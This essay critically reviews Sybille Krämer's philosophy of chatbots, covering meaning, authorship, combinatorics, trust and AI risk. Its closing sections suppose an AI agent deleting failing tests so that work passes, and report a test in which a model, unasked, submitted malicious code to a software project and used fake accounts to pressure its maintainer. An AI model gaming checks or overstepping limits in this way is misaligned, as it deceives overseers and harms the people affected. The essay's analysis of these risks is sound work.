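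Because she defines meaning-sensitivity as human-like understanding, her account of the debate also leaves out people who think that LLMs understand in some other way. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) describe such a view in a passage about "new modes of understanding", which Durt and Krämer quote. Durt and Krämer admit that the line between understanding and its absence is less clear-cut than it first appears, and add that "understanding" may be the wrong concept.

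Krämer does not explain what non-human understanding consists of. If she means the calculation of token relations, the term "understanding" adds nothing to the description of chatbots as "meaning-blind". If she means something more, chatbots are not simply blind to meaning, and her third position is a real alternative that she has yet to describe.

### A purely textual world?

Krämer also argues that chatbots have no access to anything outside text, so that "the world" inside them remains closed. She jokingly calls this a "post-structuralist paradise", after the school of thought associated with Jacques Derrida's sentence "there is nothing outside the text". But she says LLMs lack a reference to the world "at least at the current stage", and she leaves aside image and video generation.

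That stage was already ending when she wrote. ChatGPT has accepted photographs since 2023. A typical model that accepts images cuts each one into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes these vectors together with those of the text. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, presented in 2025, turns camera images and instructions into movements for a robot's arms. Agents operate browsers and run programs. When a program crashes, the agent receives an error message, which is text, but its content depends on what happened in the computer.

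The claim that chatbots are confined to a closed world of text is therefore false for many systems of 2025 and 2026. The damage to Krämer's theory is moderate, because a photograph is also a flat surface, its patches become points, and her own example of cats and dogs was about pictures. A connection to the world also does not amount to understanding, since a thermostat has one too. But she can no longer cite the closed world of text as a general reason for denying that chatbots understand.

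The media philosopher David Gunkel thinks the objection that LLMs have never seen a chair was never a good one. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, he places it in the tradition of "logocentrism", which treats words as stand-ins for things outside language. He instead follows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom signs have meaning through their differences from other signs. For example, someone who looks up a word in a dictionary finds only more words. Gunkel accepts that ChatGPT does not truly comprehend language, but he insists its texts have meaning, because the meaning of any text arises when people read it.

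Krämer agrees with Gunkel that people have no direct, sign-free access to the world, and she names a line of philosophers from Leibniz to Wilfrid Sellars who thought so. But she objects that Gunkel turns the chatbot into a picture of what human language has always been, which brings back a hidden anthropomorphism. People have bodies with a metabolism, she argues, and these bodies are bound up with other bodies and with an environment, so people do not live in a universe of texts.

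This is a good answer to the dictionary example, since a child learns the word "wet" partly by getting wet. Leibniz's equations would give Krämer a more exact example. The equation *ab* = *ba* holds for rectangles, numbers and concepts, so it does not determine what *a* and *b* stand for. Relations among tokens might leave the same question open, although a whole language contains so many relations that few other interpretations could satisfy them all.

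Embodiment plays a smaller role in Krämer's argument than it did in Hubert Dreyfus's. Durt, Froese and Fuchs point out in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that Dreyfus wanted to show what computers cannot do, and that AI systems now do many of those things. Having a body still makes a difference to how people mean what they say, but a chatbot's lack of one is no longer a reliable way to predict what it will be unable to write.

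### Synthesis or combinatorics

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi gives the models more credit. In a 2024 article, she draws on Immanuel Kant's concept of synthesis, the activity by which the mind combines many experiences or concepts into a unified whole. She argues that because LLMs also assemble and summarise, they work with real language and real meaning rather than merely faking them. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) adds that the resulting unity is that of a structure, not a self, and that LLMs create their own internal representational reality.

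She was replying to Shane Denson, who objects to the idea of this separate reality. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea of entirely different conceptual schemes. Davidson thought that if people could translate nothing of what someone said, they would have no reason to regard it as language. People can read what chatbots write. For Denson, generative AI intervenes in "this, the only world" rather than building other worlds.

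Krämer tries to reconcile them. She suggests that Fazi may be describing two perspectives on one world, much as the duck and the rabbit are two aspects of one drawing. This friendly reading does not fit Fazi's reply very well, since Fazi defends the internal reality that Denson attacks.

Krämer likes Fazi's idea of "synoptic" computing because a flat surface offers a synopsis, a view of many things at once. She objects to tracing the idea to Kant, because his theory describes the human mind and would again make the mind a model for the machine. She proposes the history of combinatorics instead. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher born in the thirteenth century, assigned letters to nine divine attributes, including goodness, greatness and wisdom, and systematically combined them into 36 pairs. The pair of goodness and greatness, for example, suggests the statement that goodness is great. Leibniz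 took up Llull's idea in his 1666 dissertation on the art of combinations. In this tradition, people reach new thoughts by rearranging signs outside their heads, so there is no need to suppose that the device resembles a mind.

Krämer herself notes that combinatorics requires a formal language and that token statistics lack the strict compositionality of one, but she does not pursue the problem. Another difference seems at least as important. Llull's scheme produces all 36 pairs and leaves the user to decide which are worth considering, whereas an LLM ranks the possible continuations. Combinatorics does not explain this ranking, which makes the text fit its context.

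### Patterns of use

Durt and colleagues agree with Krämer that nobody should ascribe understanding to LLMs, but they argue from human speech, while she argues from surfaces and calculation. They reject Bender and Koller's 2020 claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. They reply that form and meaning are not that separate, because people's use of language leaves statistical traces in what they write. A model that captures these traces therefore captures some aspects of meaning, though in a distorted way.

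Durt and colleagues compare speaking to making a collage. Speakers often start a sentence without knowing how it will end, and they rely on familiar phrases, which also shape what they think and feel. LLMs rearrange the same phrases statistically. When the researchers asked GPT-3 about strange or unfamiliar experiences, its answer described feeling more anxious since the pandemic began and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. LaMDA, a Google model, produced text about a "very deep fear" of being switched off, and the engineer chatting with it came to believe that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues recognise this fear as a cliché, familiar from the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

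Krämer looks for the decisive regularities below the level of meaning, in groups of letters that readers never notice, while Durt and colleagues look for them in expressions that people use and understand. Evidence from inside the models fits the second account better, because a pattern for Texas, or a pattern for smallness used across three languages, is hard to describe as letter statistics. Durt and colleagues also do not need Krämer's sharp contrast between blind and sensitive, since on their account a model can reflect part of a text's meaning without understanding it.

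Durt and colleagues deny that LLMs understand language because they think the patterns of existing writing better explain what LLMs produce. Their explanation is most convincing for the kind of output they had available, such as a chatbot's talk of fear, which clichés explain very well. Clichés explain less well how agents supply the missing steps of a proof, where a familiar phrase in the wrong place would fail the check. Their case, like Krämer's, is therefore weaker wherever the patterns of existing writing explain less of the output.

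## Writing, authorship and responsible use

Krämer's advice on using chatbots depends on her claim that AI is becoming a cultural technique, a shared routine in which people use symbols as tools. If she is right, people have to learn to live with chatbots, much as they learned to read and calculate. Her advice does not depend on exactly what the machines understand.

### Why expert systems did not qualify

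A doctor might have consulted an expert system about a blood infection, but most people never came across one and were no worse off. Today people use AI every day in search engines, navigation and spam filters. In the conversation she published with Schröter, Krämer adds that people can instruct chatbots in ordinary language and increasingly need AI to take part in society. They can still do without it, she says, but only in the way that illiterate people can lead a "special existence" in a literate culture.

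Krämer's point about dependence is the weakest when applied to chatbots. Her examples are mostly older applications such as online banking and web search, and hardly anyone needed a chatbot in daily life in 2023. According to Nunn, she still describes LLMs in her 2025 book as about to become a cultural technique.

Krämer herself notes that AI also differs from arithmetic in that pupils have to practise written addition, whereas a spam filter works without its user doing anything. She calls such AI a "background cultural technology". Chatbots lie somewhere in between, because anyone who can write can instruct one, but judging the answer takes more skill.

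### The comparison with writing and printing

In the abstract HeiCAD published for her Düsseldorf keynote, Krämer expects AI to change how people handle information and knowledge as fundamentally as writing and the printing press did. Her Aachen abstract for c:o/re extends the comparison with printing to "scholarly primitives", the basic activities of research, such as finding, comparing and annotating sources. In her Goethe-Institut essay *Digitalism as a cultural technique*, she uses the steam engine as the comparison instead.

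In her conversation with Schröter, Krämer argues that because ancient Greece had no holy book, written texts could become part of debates for and against claims. Plato's dialogues brought into writing a kind of dispute that Greeks already knew from their law courts. Speech survived and later gained new forms, such as the academic lecture. On this view, a new medium adds to the older ones and changes them, and its effects depend on the culture that takes it up. The comparison therefore suggests that AI will matter a great deal, but it can't be used to predict how.

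A chatbot composes a new text for each request, whereas a printing press copies a text that somebody has written, so every reader of an edition gets the same words. Two pupils who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, neither of which has an author in the usual sense, and so may lack the shared wording that a textbook would give them to argue about.

### Original text from other people's work

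Krämer told Schröter that the images and texts people now generate are each "unique, not plagiarized". In her 2025 essay, she goes further and calls this originality, meaning that a chatbot does not retrieve finished passages from the internet. This is usually true, but producing something new is a modest achievement, since a random string of 30 letters has almost certainly never appeared before either. Originality in the stronger sense also requires that the text be worth reading.

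Even the modest claim has exceptions, because models memorise some of their training texts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI after ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. Plagiarism is also a matter of credit, so a student who paraphrases someone else's argument without naming them has plagiarised even without copying a sentence.

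Krämer writes at length about how chatbots depend on other people's work. They draw on humanity's written memory, and she refers to the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's work on the click workers who label training data for low pay. People also do such work unknowingly when a website asks them to decipher distorted letters to show that they are human, because their answers can become training data. For Krämer, a chatbot's skill is therefore a collective human achievement that individuals can use.

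She compares this with a library, which gives readers access to knowledge that none of them could survey alone. The library's catalogue helps by flattening each book into an index card. But the card keeps the author's name, while the model's training removes most links between a statement and the person who made it. Krämer mentions copyright to Schröter only as one item in a list of problems, though for the people affected it can be the main one. *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* ("Is ChatGPT killing the German essay?"; Bajohr, George and Paterno, 2025) brings together a media scholar who wrote a novel with the help of AI and a bestselling novelist whose books became training material without her consent. Krämer's word "originality" describes the scholar's situation much better than the novelist's.

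In her short answers on the Goethe-Institut profile page *Sybille Krämer*, Krämer comes closest to saying what makes something a work. Her example is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the French collective Obvious made with a neural network in 2018. She thinks it shows that art rests on social recognition and has no intrinsic definition. The portrait also shows how unevenly people give that recognition. Christie's sold it for $432,500 as Obvious's work, although the collective had relied on code that a teenage programmer, Robbie Barrat, had shared online.

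### What function words reveal

Krämer's example of author attribution shows that a text can point to a person in ways the person never intended. Scholars count inconspicuous words such as "and", "nevertheless" and "however", rank them by frequency, and compare the ranking with those of texts by known writers. Writers choose their metaphors but rarely notice how often they write "however". Krämer stresses that these habits lie on the surface of the text, where a computer can count them, rather than hidden behind it.

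The best-known case, which she does not discuss, concerns the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the US Constitution. Both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claims to twelve of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace found in the 1960s that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about 0.2 times. In 2,000 words one would therefore expect six uses from Hamilton and 0.4 from Madison. If the word fell at random, the probability of finding none at all would be:

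- for Hamilton, e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025
- for Madison, e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67

An essay of that length would be about 270 times as likely to contain no "upon" if Madison wrote it as if Hamilton did. Real prose is less regular than this calculation assumes, so Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many words. They concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

Krämer uses author attribution to defend statistics against the charge that it only finds averages. Statistics can also pick out an individual, though never with certainty. But author attribution identifies a source of verbal habits, which need not be a person, since chatbots have such habits too. After ChatGPT appeared, the verb "delve" became far more common in scientific abstracts. Counting such words can suggest that a chatbot helped to write an abstract, but it can't establish who is responsible for the findings.

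### Gunkel and the idea of the author

Gunkel thinks chatbots show that the original author is a social construction. He relies on Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault, two French thinkers of the 1960s. Barthes argued that the author is a modern figure who emerged after the Middle Ages, as European societies came to prize the individual. He added that where a shaman or storyteller recites a narrative, people may admire the performance but do not credit the performer with genius. Foucault described the author as a function that societies use to settle who is speaking. Gunkel concludes that texts by chatbots are literally "unauthorized", since no living voice stands behind them, and that this shows the authority of all writing was always a social arrangement.

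Krämer accepts Gunkel's criticism of the Western habit of putting the living voice above writing, including his doubts about the solitary, original author. In much of her own work, she similarly regards thinking as something people do together, with signs and tools they did not invent. But she does not follow him in treating chatbots as a model of how people have always used language. In these texts, she does not assess the idea of the author separately or offer a full theory of authorship.

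Such a theory would have to deal with responsibility. Money is a social construction too, and people still have to pay their debts. If a leaflet recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, readers need to know who wrote it, whatever the history of the concept of authorship. In Nunn's account of Krämer's book, people remain responsible for the criteria by which they judge whether a chatbot's output is true. Krämer thus gives the people who use the text a part of the author's role that Gunkel's argument leaves unfilled.

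### Co-performance

In the Cologne lecture, Krämer proposes that people see their relation to machines less as replacement and competition and more as mutual assistance in "co-performance". She means that humans and machines achieve something together through different abilities. A pocket calculator, for example, is useful because it does not calculate as people do in their heads. She suggests to Schröter that the interaction could resemble a game in which players take turns.

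This describes a conversation with a chatbot well. A user asks for a summary, notices that it leaves out an objection, and asks again. It fits agents less well, since they may work for hours after a single instruction, which leaves the human player very few turns.

Co-performance does not rule out replacement either. Suppose a company used to pay a translator for its manuals and now has an employee correct a chatbot's drafts. The employee and the chatbot work together just as Krämer describes, but the translator has lost the commission. Calculating machines similarly took work from the people, often women, who were employed as "computers". Krämer is right that a machine need not resemble a worker to be useful, but employers can also replace workers with machines that don't resemble them.

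### Useful but not trustworthy

Krämer told Schröter that people cannot verify about 85% of what they know, but learn it from others, and that trust turns what they hear into knowledge. In 2023 she said they should trust ChatGPT "not at all", because its texts were purely fictional and had no internal check on their truth, though she added that developers were working on this. By 2025 she was calling chatbots' texts "increasingly" usable for gaining knowledge, and in her 2026 Aachen abstract she calls the exchange with them "often epistemically useful".

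These statements are compatible, since people can use a source without trusting it. A programmer can test a chatbot's code by running it, and a student can look up a book it recommends. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together often can't check the answer without consulting another source. If people depend on others for 85% of their knowledge, they will often be in this position.

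"Fictional" also misdescribes a chatbot's errors. A novelist does not claim that the events took place, but someone who asks a chatbot about a train expects a correct answer. Many chatbots now also search the web and link to the pages they use, so their answers no longer come from training alone.

AI assistants still make mistakes. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Developers have since replaced the models behind those assistants, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026. They do show that, more than two years after Krämer's warning, answers with links and a confident tone could still be inaccurate.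 Her "not at all" was nevertheless too strong as a general rule, because how much a person should rely on an answer depends on the system, the subject and the consequences of a mistake.

Krämer has changed her mind about whether people communicate with chatbots. In 2023 she said the sociologist Elena Esposito had argued "convincingly" that computers now run on artificial communication. According to Nunn, Krämer questions the term in her 2025 book because she thinks communication requires understanding. She also denies that chatbots perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising, since they lack intentions and agency. She prefers the term "technical mediation", in which the chatbot is a medium between an individual user and the collective memory in its training data. This fits her advice on trust, because such a medium does not vouch for its output.

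### Opaque models and personal data

Krämer doubts that "explainable AI" can make AI explainable. In the Goethe-Institut essay, she argues that the internal model of a trained algorithm becomes less visible as the algorithm becomes more successful. People have always used technology without understanding it, and she thinks they can reduce this ignorance but never eliminate it. She would rather they learn to act under uncertainty. She points out that a doctor reading an X-ray is probably more uncertain than a system trained on thousands of X-rays.

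The comparison with older technology is limited because mechanics understand how an engine works even if drivers do not, whereas nobody fully knows why a trained network gives a particular answer. Krämer grants this when she says that predictive algorithms greatly enlarge the area of ignorance. Answers can still be explained in part. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, showed that a pattern for Texas influenced the answer "Austin". Explanation matters more in some cases than in others, and a woman whose bank refuses her a loan needs a reason she can dispute rather than advice on living with uncertainty.

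Krämer sees one benefit in biased algorithms. When they reproduce prejudices in their training data, they make these prejudices visible, so people can use AI as a mirror. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began posting racist messages in 2016, and the company took it offline. Tay's bias was easy to see because it posted in public. But if a program that sorts job applications disadvantages older women, none of them can tell from a single rejection. Somebody has to gather the decisions and compare them to reveal the bias.

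Krämer sees a dilemma in the use of personal data. Applications become more convenient as they collect more data, and less convenient when that data is protected. Cookie banners reduce control over one's data to ticking a box. She also thinks that merging patients' data would make digitisation in Germany much more helpful. She asks whether keeping control of one's data is part of the new cultural technique or whether such sovereignty was always an illusion, but does not answer the question.

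Individuals cannot solve this dilemma, but legislators can change the default. In 2025, Germany began giving everyone with statutory health insurance an electronic patient record by default, though patients could still object. Such defaults probably affect more people than any amount of training in data sovereignty.

### Criticism of AI and of its critics

When Schröter asks what else is wrong with AI, Krämer first points to the enormous amounts of data and electricity that neural networks need. She says this need for data creates new opportunities for abuse.

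She then objects to misleading language. "Data mining" suggests that data lie in the ground like ore, although people have to produce them. "Self-learning" suggests an independence that she says does not exist, because people label the data, adjust the system and decide when it is good enough. Her example is Libratus, a program that beat four leading poker players in 2017. She says its creators had to train it at night during the competition. But some programs need much less human input, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess the same year by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. People still chose the game and built the program, so "self-learning" exaggerates its independence, but less than Krämer suggests.

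Krämer also criticises the dominance of English and of Anglo-Saxon culture in the training data. She attributes chatbots' answers in other languages to machine translation, which is wrong for models like ChatGPT, because they learn German from German texts. But English does dominate the training data, and a chatbot that writes fluent German can still reproduce American assumptions.

Krämer is at least as critical of her colleagues in the humanities. She thinks they like to attack apocalyptic or euphoric myths about AI and mistake this for criticism of AI itself. She also doubts that scholars can judge technology from above, since she follows the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer in seeing them as participants with prejudices of their own. She calls instead for "sobriety", by which she means first understanding the technology to some extent and then freeing its use from myths. She still regards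 AI as a toolbox, though an interactive one.

### Is human irrationality the danger?

Krämer ends her conversation with Schröter by saying that people should fear "the irrationality of people" rather than the intelligence and rationality of machines. She makes the same point in her short answers for the Goethe-Institut. Media theorist Felix Stalder holds a similar view in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit* ("Artificial intelligence and the public sphere") (2026). He denies that AI is or will become autonomous, and argues that people use it to shape public debate to suit themselves.

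But people who use AI to shape public debate in their own interest may be acting quite rationally. The same is true of those behind the dangers that concern Mühlhoff, whose research on click workers Krämer cites. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, a note on a Swiss television interview, Mühlhoff (2026) points to the growing ties between technology companies and the state, and to the use of AI to sort people. A government that uses AI to find its opponents may fully understand what it is doing, and better reasoning would only make it more effective.

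Krämer's contrast also leaves out dangers that come from machines without human-like minds. If a company tells an AI agent to make a program pass all its tests, the agent can repair the program or delete the tests that fail. If its training rewarded passed tests, it may well delete them, and it needs no consciousness, resentment or wish for power to do so. Krämer's case against anthropomorphism counters stories of rebellious robots, but it does not rule out this danger. If anything, an intelligence as alien as she describes should be harder to predict.

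Such behaviour has already occurred. hpd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report on a symposium in Nuremberg, mentions models that cross legal and moral limits during everyday tasks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, without being asked, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

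A reply can be reconstructed from Krämer's idea of co-performance, though she has not made it herself. On this view, the model did not act alone. People trained it, set the task, connected it to the internet and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the whole arrangement failed and the people in charge of it are responsible. This is a convincing account of responsibility, but it does not support the claim about irrationality, because people can set up a test for good reasons and still fail to foresee what a model will do. To prevent another incident, they have to study the machine's behaviour as well as their own.

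They also have to decide which agents may use the internet, who monitors them and who pays for any damage. Krämer says little about such rules. She mostly recommends attitudes and skills, such as sobriety, some technical understanding and "epistemic patience", a phrase Nunn quotes from her book. But she does consider institutions. In the same chapter, which discusses open access to research, she argues that digital means can solve the problems of digitisation only within a culture's legal, political and economic conditions.
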